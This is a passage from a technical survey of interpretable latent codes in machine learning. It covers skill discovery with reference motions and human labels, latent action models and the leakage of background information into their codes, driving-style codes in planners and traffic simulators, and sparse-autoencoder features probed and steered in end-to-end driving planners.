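Reizinger and colleagues also proved that an agent with the highest possible action entropy cannot have diverse skills. Such an agent chooses all actions with equal probability whatever its skill, so an observer cannot infer the skill from its behaviour. They take this as an argument against strong entropy bonuses. The proof covers only this extreme case, so it does not show that the milder bonus in DIAYN is harmful.

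### Reference motions and human labels

Skills can be spread widely without being meaningful, especially for a complex body. When Rho and colleagues applied METRA to a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions, its arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and arbitrarily. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, and only a small share of them resemble human movement.

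Rho and colleagues therefore gave their method 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before any exploration, they trained an encoder to map all the states in one motion to the same direction, and different motions to different directions. They then used DIAYN's reward with this encoder as the inference network. For the code z_m of a recorded motion, the reward becomes

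r = C + κ μ(s)ᵀz_m,

where μ(s) is the encoder's direction for the current state and C and κ are constants. The agent earns more when its state resembles those in the motion, so DIAYN's reward now trains it to imitate. Directions between the recorded motions produced variations on them. A single policy learned to run, sidestep, punch and move backwards, and it could also vary each of these. The skills make sense to people largely because people chose the 20 motions.

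Human labels can provide similar guidance during training. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) begin with ordinary skill discovery, then ask a person to assign short clips to categories or mark them as irrelevant. For an agent learning football, "running" and "kicking the ball" would be categories, and a clip of sleeping would be irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and its predictions provide an additional reward.

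Hussonnois and colleagues reserve an equal share of the skills for each category, so that the skills don't all drift towards the easiest one. A skill assigned to "kicking the ball" receives the extra reward only when the network classifies its behaviour as kicking. The weight of this reward starts at zero and rises as labels come in, so the agent explores freely at first.

Earlier methods asked people which of two clips they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues proved that the chance of learning something about a relevant category from one such comparison falls in proportion to the number of categories, whereas the chance of learning it from a label does not depend on that number. In their tests, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and do backflips, and a walker learned to balance, walk and run. On later tasks, their method generally did better than both skill discovery without feedback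 and a method based on preferences. But a program simulated all the human feedback, so these experiments do not show how consistently people would label the clips or whether they would find the skills meaningful.

### Latent actions

Videos of people and robots are plentiful, but few include a record of the actions. Latent action models try to infer them. The tennis models of Menapace and colleagues, which learned a small set of player movements from unlabelled matches, are an early example. Most recent versions have two parts. An inverse model receives two consecutive observations, o and o′, and outputs a code for what happened between them:

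z = inverse(o, o′).

A forward model receives only the earlier observation and the code, and predicts the later one:

ô′ = forward(o, z).

Training makes the prediction ô′ as close as possible to o′. The code must be small, because otherwise the inverse model could pass all of o′ through it. Researchers hope that the shortest description of the change is the action that caused it. They can then use the codes as substitute action labels to train a robot policy, or as controls for a model that generates video.

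Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, examined this hope in a version simple enough to solve exactly. Each observation is a vector, and

o′ = o + q + ε,

where q is the change caused by the agent's action and ε is every other change. Both models are linear, so z = Co + Do′ and ô′ = Ao + Bz. Substituting these into the prediction error gives

ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(q + ε).

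If the changes are uncorrelated with o, the best choice of A makes the first bracket zero. Training then minimises the average of ‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖², which is principal component analysis of the changes between frames. With a code of k numbers, the model keeps only the k directions in which the frames change most.

The objective does not distinguish q from ε, so the code first captures whichever is larger. Suppose a robot arm causes changes with a variance of 1 and a person walking behind it causes changes with a variance of 4. If the code has room for only one of them, following the person leaves an error of 1 and following the arm leaves an error of 4, so the trained code will follow the person. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the code first captured whichever changes were larger, those caused by the action or those caused by other agents. When the other agents caused larger changes,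 no code size captured the action without also capturing those changes. Random noise spread evenly over the image did little harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so does not alter which directions have the most variance.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the code tends to carry only the part of the action that the current observation does not predict. If a driver always brakes at a red light, for example, the forward model can predict the braking from the light alone, so the code doesn't need to include it. Recordings of consistent experts may therefore be poor material for learning latent actions, and more exploratory behaviour would help.

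Even without background motion, the code can contain unnecessary information about the scene, because the forward model can subtract it out. Zhang and colleagues analysed a remedy from earlier work, which is to alter the images differently for the inverse and forward models, for example by cropping. In the linear model, this removes the scene from the code and gives "no change" the same code everywhere. To deal with background motion, they trained the code to predict the true action where it was known. In their simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough even when other agents caused the larger changes.

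### Leakage from the next frame

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, extended the linear analysis by representing the background explicitly. If the background changes between two frames, its new appearance is visible only in the later one. The forward model is not given that frame, so the information can reach it only through the code. Lee and colleagues proved that, if the background varies enough, the code in every optimal linear model depends on the next frame's background.

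One test of LAPA, an existing latent action model, used pairs of videos in which robots with different bodies made the same movement. The inverse model inferred a code from a first frame showing robot A and a next frame showing robot B. The forward model then used that code to predict what followed the frame with robot A. If the code had described only the movement, the prediction would have shown robot A in its new position. It looked like robot B instead, so the code also contained information about the robot's appearance.

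According to their analysis, the amount of background noise depends on how often the background changes and how strongly the model's image features react to those changes. This suggests using features that react less to the background, such as those from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images. Another remedy is to infer the code from one version of a scene and use it to predict the next frame in another version, such as the same movement seen from a different camera. Only information that holds in both versions helps with this prediction. A third remedy is to train the code to predict something that barely depends on the background, such as the true action or the motion of points in the image.

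Lee and colleagues tried these remedies on Bridge V2, a data set of real robot recordings. The table shows the error when a linear map predicts the movement of the robot's hand from the code. Always guessing the average movement would score about 1. The leakage column is positive if, after a swap like the one above, the prediction looks more like the wrong robot than the right one.

| Training | Error in hand movement | Leakage (decibels) |
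|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | +0.69 |
| Codes swapped between versions | 0.359 | −3.18 |
| DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 |
| Action labels | 0.120 | −3.95 |

All three remedies greatly reduced leakage, but only action labels made the code predict movement well. Each also needs something that plain video lacks (labels, matched scenes or a network trained elsewhere). The table omits hand rotation and gripper opening because no model predicted them better than guessing the average. In a separate test on a simulated running cheetah with changing camera and colours, the remedies raised the normalised score of a policy trained on latent actions from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

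### Reading a single latent action

Researchers usually check what a latent action contains by training a probe, a simple model that predicts known actions from it. In *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (November 2026), Jiang, Sun and colleagues built both the inverse and the forward model from a pretrained video generator, then trained a probe to predict four camera and movement controls, each with three possible settings. With 50 labelled videos, the probe got all four right 88% of the time in first-person videos and 94% in third-person ones.

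A code that does well on the probe can still contain information other than the action. When Jiang and colleagues built the inverse model from V-JEPA2, a different pretrained video network, the probe did slightly better, at 89% and 96%. But a linear map could now also predict much of the variation in the source video's average colours from the code. When they applied these codes to new scenes, the generated videos picked up the source's appearance.

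Each latent action in this model consists of 32 continuous numbers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting an individual latent action "still largely relies on inspecting" the video it came from. That video shows the movement, the scene and the camera angle together, so finding out which of them the latent action encodes requires trying it in other scenes.

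## Style codes and internal features in large driving models (2020–2026)

A style code is useful only if it means the same thing in every scene, because a passenger who chooses cautious driving expects it on every road. Some researchers build such a code into a planner or a traffic simulator before training. Others train a planner without one and then search its internal activity for features that a person can name.

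### Clustered styles and predefined styles

Traffic simulators have used latent variables since at least 2021, when TrafficSim generated the joint behaviour of several road users from them. TrafficBots (2023) gives each road user a latent "personality". More recent systems differ mainly in where their styles come from.

*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of human drivers at urban junctions. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a simulator that also renders camera images. *D3-MoE* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) present planners with a choice of driving styles.

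| System | Source of the styles | Supervision | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction simulator | groups of small networks that form during imitation | recorded driving, no style labels | example scenes, match with real traffic |
| Simulator with camera images | three clusters of recent motion | recorded driving and a pretrained style encoder | match with real traffic |
| D3-MoE planner | rules that speed up or slow down recorded driving | one example path per style in each scene | speed, acceleration, planning score |
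| Composable planner | six existing planners | the paths those planners choose | acceleration, braking, jerk, planning score |

In the junction simulator, several small networks called experts each predict the car's next movement. A router activates the experts that suit the current traffic, and training adds or removes experts as needed. A style is a set of experts that stays fixed for a whole rollout. Hu and colleagues ran different styles from the same starting scene. In one turn, Style 1 took a wider, faster path than Style 2, so they described Style 1 as relatively aggressive and Style 2 as relatively conservative.

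The style clearly caused this difference, but the style names are less certain because they come from a few example scenes. The effect might change with the starting scene, as with MoCoGAN's tennis codes. The router also chooses experts by traffic situation during training, so a set of experts may represent a kind of situation rather than a kind of driver.

Removing the style module made the simulated traffic less realistic on all five of Hu and colleagues' measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from real traffic, which is zero for identical distributions, rose from 0.013 to 0.083 for the time to collision at the start of an interaction. The module helps the simulator, but this could be because several experts can represent more behaviour than one network can.

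The simulator with camera images infers a style from each car's recent motion, much as Burn-InfoGAIL did, and assigns it to one of three clusters. On 288 difficult scenarios, its average divergence from real interactions was 0.0074, compared with 0.0485 for the best earlier system. The systems tested differed only in the model that controls the surrounding cars, but those models differ in more than their use of clusters. The comparison therefore does not show how much the clusters contributed or what each one means.

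Feng and colleagues defined three driving styles before training their planner to produce them. The recorded path is "normal". For "aggressive", a program multiplies the recorded speed by 1.05 to 1.25, within limits set by the road. For "conservative", it lowers the speed and leaves more room behind the car ahead. If the result is still poor, it makes the car brake harder and keep to the centre of the lane.

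The trained planner drove faster and accelerated harder under "aggressive", as its training examples had. But it turned the steering more and produced more sideways acceleration in the conservative style than in the normal one. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the lane-centre rule, since human drivers cut corners slightly to smooth their path. A passenger might not find this comfortable. The label therefore guarantees only that the planner imitates the rules, which can include something the label does not suggest.

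D3-MoE also uses clustering, though not for its styles. It has five experts for steering and three for speed. K-means assigns each recorded path to a steering expert based on changes in heading and sideways position, and to a speed expert based on average speed and acceleration. The groups have clear names, such as "sharp left" and "braking", because they are based on hand-picked measurements that already had clear meanings.

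### Existing planners as examples of style

Zheng and colleagues object to fixed labels such as those in *StyleDrive*, which marks recordings as aggressive, normal or conservative. They found that in 77.5% of the "conservative" scenes, the car was moving at less than 2 metres per second. A car can be that slow because it is waiting at a red light, whatever the driver's style.

They treated each of six existing planners as a driver instead, and trained a small add-on to their own planner to copy each one. If h₀ is the planner's usual internal representation of a scene and h_p is the representation with the add-on for planner p, the style is the difference between them:

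c = h₀ + α(h_p − h₀).

With α = 0 the planner drives as usual, and with α = 1 it drives fully in the copied style. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect with an assertiveness score, H, which averages standardised values of acceleration, braking and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Human driving scores zero. For the planner DiffusionDriveV2, increasing α from 0 to 1 steadily raised H from 0.47 to 3.24. For GTRS, a smoother planner, the same increase lowered H from 0.47 to 0.05.

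This is good evidence that the code works as a continuous control, because H follows α over a whole test set and not just in selected clips. The code controls something narrower than "assertiveness" suggests. A planner that brakes abruptly because it predicts other cars poorly would also get a high H. The copies also did not reproduce how close the original planners came to other road users. All six originals left larger gaps than human drivers, and all six copies left smaller ones.

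Zheng and colleagues also compared how much of H the two kinds of style explained after accounting for the scene. The *StyleDrive* labels explained a further 3.7% of the variance, and driver identity explained 23.2%. The comparison is biased towards identity, because 16 drivers (15 planners and the human record) provided paths for the same scenes, whereas each human recording shows one drive with one label. Even so, the result supports comparing drivers in identical scenes before calling a difference a style.

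Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, wanted a single number that always means more aggressive driving when it increases. They argue that style codes from VAEs and GANs usually mix several properties and so cannot provide this. Their model learns a style value V from pairs of examples, and the probability that the first is more aggressive is

e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂).

If the two values are 2 and 1, this is 0.73. Liu and colleagues wrote a scoring rule to avoid asking people to compare thousands of pairs. The score rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises with a shorter distance to that vehicle and a larger deviation from the lane line. A separate VAE code captures the remaining variation, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout.

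The comparisons single out one direction in the code, which unlabelled data could not do. They also fix that direction's meaning in advance, so the model cannot reveal differences between drivers that the scoring rule omits.

### The LAP planner's latent map

*LAP* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a latent code to make planning faster. A VAE first compresses each future path into ten numbers. A second model learns to generate those numbers for the current scene by removing noise from a random starting point, and the VAE's decoder turns them into a path. The paper also describes the code as representing the driver's high-level intentions, separate from the details of motion.

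Their main evidence about its meaning is a coloured map, which they made in three steps:

1. They took 100,000 recorded paths, divided them into ten groups with k-means, and treated each group as an intention.
2. They encoded another 100,000 paths and used UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, to draw the ten-number codes in two dimensions.
3. They coloured each point according to the k-means group of its path.

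Most colours formed compact regions with little overlap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the codes are "well aligned with high-level semantic modes of driving".

The map does not support that conclusion, because the colours and the codes both come from the shape of the path. K-means gives similar paths the same colour. The VAE has to rebuild each path from its code, so similar paths will usually get similar codes. A map of the raw path coordinates, with no learned code, would probably show coloured regions too. The map does show that the compression keeps similar paths together.

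The k-means groups may not match intentions. For example, suppose three cars each drive for five seconds. One drives straight at 10 metres per second and ends 50 metres ahead. Another drives straight at 15 metres per second and ends 75 metres ahead. A third changes lanes at 10 metres per second and ends about 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side. The first and third cars end about 3.5 metres apart, while the first two end 25 metres apart, so k-means would group the first and third together, although most people would say that the first two had the same intention. K-means also failed to recover any of the four programmed styles in the recordings used to test Burn-InfoGAIL.

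The training objective gives little reason to expect the separation either. Zhang and colleagues call their model a β-VAE, but they weight the term that keeps codes close to the prior by only one millionth, so the model mostly learns to rebuild paths accurately.

The map would be informative if its colours came from labels not derived from the path, such as the 75 scene types in nuPlan, the data set that supplied the recordings. Those colours could have disagreed with the codes. Zhang and colleagues also do not report changing the ten numbers one at a time, which would show what each does to the path.

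The code improves planning whether or not a person can interpret its ten numbers. On a set of hard scenarios, the planner scored 78.5, against 75.4 for a similar model that works on the path directly, and took about 22 milliseconds per plan instead of 203. Its alternative paths for the same scene were also farther apart, by an average of 2.03 metres compared with 0.88.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

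Researchers who study a trained planner start from its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for each input. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more features than it has activations, so the features share them.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this sharing by rewriting the activations x as a longer or equally long list of features z, of which only a few may be active at once:

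z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k)) and x̂ = W_dec z.

The encoder matrix W_enc gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative score with zero. The decoder matrix W_dec then uses the remaining features to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the activations x. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂.

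Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, and an autoencoder has learned three features with these directions:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (0, 1)
- feature 3: (0.6, 0.8)

If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the activations (1.3, 1.6) give scores of 1.3, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. With k = 1, only feature 3 stays active, and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.24, 1.65), which is close to the original. If feature 3 is active whenever a traffic light is red, a researcher can identify a red light from that feature, but could not have done so from either original number alone.

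The limit on active features is the kind of inductive bias that is necessary under the impossibility theorem, because rotating the code would usually spread one active feature over several. But the bias favours features that can reconstruct the activations with only a few active at once, and these may not be the features that people would name.

Researchers first used the method widely on language models. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, credit Swann and colleagues (2026) with extending it to robot policies that combine vision, language and action. In that work, changing individual features could steer the robot's movements. Gagvani and colleagues then applied the method to a driving planner that has no language model.

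### Features that match the planned route

Gagvani and colleagues' planner receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and the route intent ("left", "straight" or "right"). It combines the past motion and the intent into a list of 384 numbers. Four processing blocks then add information from the image to this list, and the planner proposes 50 paths and selects the one with the best predicted score. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the list after the last block. The autoencoder had 384 features, at most 24 of which could be active at once.

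They grouped the features without using any labels:

1. They kept the 258 features that were active in between 0.5% and 50% of 106,360 test scenes.
2. They linked two features if their on–off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35.
3. They treated each connected set of three or more features as a cluster, which gave four clusters with 161 features in total.

They then assigned each scene to its most active cluster and labelled each cluster with the most common intent among its scenes. Two clusters corresponded to driving straight, one to turning left and one to turning right. These labels matched the true intent in 98.3% of scenes. The two "straight" clusters differed in speed. In the 50 scenes that activated each most strongly, the average speed was about one standard deviation below the overall mean for one cluster and about one above it for the other.

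The planner received the intent as an input, so it did not have to work out from the image that the car was about to turn left. Speed was also available from the past motion. The experiment therefore shows only that information given to the planner remains easy to find after four blocks of processing and organises many of the features.

The overall accuracy of 98.3% also depends on how common each intent is. The clusters were right for 99.8% of straight scenes, 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns, so between 78% and 89% of all scenes must have been straight. Always answering "straight" would be right equally often. The average over the three intents, weighted equally, is 93.0%, which is still a strong match compared with 33% for guessing.

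The clusters did not depend much on the grouping method. A different algorithm put 94.3% of the features in the same groups. A stricter threshold of 0.40 kept the four main clusters and added two small ones, but a looser one of 0.20 merged nearly everything into a single cluster.

Gagvani and colleagues also measured how much the features depend on each input. They took 9,000 images and ran the planner on each with all three intents and two artificial histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance in the features among the inputs:

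| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

A combination means that the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light matters more to a moving car than to a stationary one. About two thirds of the variance did not involve the image. These shares depend on the design of the test, which made all three intents equally common and used only two histories. In ordinary traffic, where most cars go straight, intent would probably account for less of the variance.

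### Editing the image and steering the features

To find features that respond to what the camera shows, Gagvani and colleagues changed only the image. They used an image-editing model to make changes such as turning green lights red or adding stop signs and pedestrians. In one scene, changing the light from green to red strongly affected a few features and made the planner stop instead of driving on.

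This is better evidence than a collection of scenes with red lights, because the car's history and route stayed the same. Scenes with red lights also tend to contain slow cars and junctions. In one failed example, however, the editing model added a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted some parked cars, so a change in the features could have had several causes.

A feature that responds to a red light might still have no influence on braking. Gagvani and colleagues tested this with feature steering, in which they increased one feature, left the others unchanged, converted the result back into activations, and let the planner choose a path. They then compared each feature's response to an edited image with its effect on braking.

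For edits that should make a car stop, 61% of the effects on braking had the expected sign, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the effect. Knowing what activates a feature is therefore little help in predicting what it will do.

Some individual features worked much better. Increasing feature 137 raised braking in every scene where Gagvani and colleagues tested it, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. It had much less effect on the other quantities they measured. But they selected it as the best of 340 active features, so these results aren't typical.

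Gagvani and colleagues also compared each feature's effect on the car's motion with the motion that normally accompanies the feature. The two agreed fairly well for sideways movement, with a correlation of 0.686 across features, and less well for braking, at 0.434. For the curvature of the path, the correlation was −0.289, and the signs matched for only 40.3% of features. If a researcher had labelled a feature "sharp curve" from the scenes in which it was active, increasing it would more often than not have made the path straighter. They note that curvature is numerically more sensitive than the other quantities, which may explain part of this.

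These mismatches may arise because one feature registers a red light while others cause the braking. Increasing a feature on its own may also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in the planner's training. All these tests used recorded scenes, so they do not show what would happen once other drivers reacted to the new path.

### Naming features and suppressing them

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, in *Driving the Wrong Way*. GTRS scores many candidate paths and has a separate output for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions and traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard placed a sparse autoencoder just before these outputs, so they could trace each feature's effect on each part of the score. Their preferred version had 256 features, of which 64 could be active.

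They used four methods to give features names:

- They looked at the scenes in which a feature was most active.
- They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. One group responded to cars ahead, with differences in distance, type and colour.
- They traced a path's score back through a feature to the camera image, which produced a heat map of the parts that mattered.
- They removed an input, such as one camera, and checked which features changed.

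The methods measure different things. A feature can be active because something is present in the scene but have little effect on the chosen path. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that heat maps can mislead, because lighting and weather have no single location in an image and the design of GTRS tends to highlight the centre whatever the feature represents. In iPad, removing the rear camera changed no features, so the planner appears not to use that camera.

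To measure a feature's effect, they replaced its value with its average over the data and recorded how much each output changed. As expected, features for a car ahead affected the predicted progress, and they affected the collision scores more for paths that would hit the car. But one of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light score.

Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a close car ahead often means a queue at a junction, so the planner may have learned to treat the car as a sign of a traffic light, which would be a useful warning about the planner. Alternatively, the feature may represent a queue at a junction, and its name may be too narrow. Scenes with a car ahead on an open road, and scenes with an empty junction, could help tell these explanations apart.

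They then suppressed three features, numbers 177, 59 and 71, by setting them to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The effect on an extended driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, was large:

| Measure | Autoencoder unchanged | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Extended driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
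| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the intervention more than made up for the loss from inserting one. The car also made less progress, and in the published examples it chose more moderate paths that kept to its lane. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effects and did not say what any of them represents, so the result is evidence only that the features affect driving.

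### Controls with random features and random networks

It is also unclear how much the choice of features mattered. Suppressing any three influential features might make a planner more hesitant, and a hesitant car leaves the road less often. Suppressing many random sets of three similarly active features would show how unusual the improvement was, but Motzkus and Bernhard do not report this test.

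With nothing suppressed, the driving score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across autoencoders of the same basic type that differed only in size. The highest of these scores was already above the original planner's 0.524. The improvement to 0.593 is larger, but part of any change in the score may come from small errors in rebuilding the activations rather than from the meaning of a feature.

A natural control for the features that matched route intent is to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a planner with random weights and repeat the clustering. Even an untrained layer converts "left", "straight" and "right" into three different lists of numbers, and some of that difference would probably survive the later blocks. If the clusters still matched the intent for 90% of scenes, most of the original 98.3% match would come from supplying the intent as an input, not from anything the planner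 had learned about driving. If the match fell to the level of always answering "straight", the original result would be due to training.

Gagvani and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as a baseline when testing whether the sparse features could improve planning. They trained a small add-on to correct the planner's choice among its 50 proposed paths. The average error of the chosen path fell by 3.44% with the sparse features as input, by 2.74% with the original activations, and by 2.86% with an encoder of the same size that started from random weights and learned the correction task directly. The sparse features were somewhat more useful for this task, but the differences are small and the researchers report no spread across repeated runs for this comparison. It also does not test whether features from a random network would have been equally easy to name.

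### Interventions on codes and on features

A built-in style code is designed to be changed, so a researcher can intervene by changing it, rerunning the planner and comparing the paths. For a style defined in advance, this tests whether the planner learned the definition, and it can expose side effects such as the extra steering in D3-MoE's conservative style. For a style that emerged from clustering, it shows that the code has an effect, but the researcher still has to name the style and test that name in scenes other than the ones that suggested it.

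Researchers usually name a sparse feature from the scenes in which it is active, before they try steering with it. Steering then provides separate evidence, which can contradict the name, as it often did for curvature, or reveal effects the name does not cover, such as feature 58's influence on the traffic-light score. A style code would probably not reveal this influence, because it describes how driving varies between styles, not how the planner scores a path.

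Using internal features requires the researcher to insert an autoencoder, which changes the planner slightly, and then test hundreds of features whose effects nobody specified. A built-in style code has far fewer settings to test, and its training can tie them to measurable behaviour.
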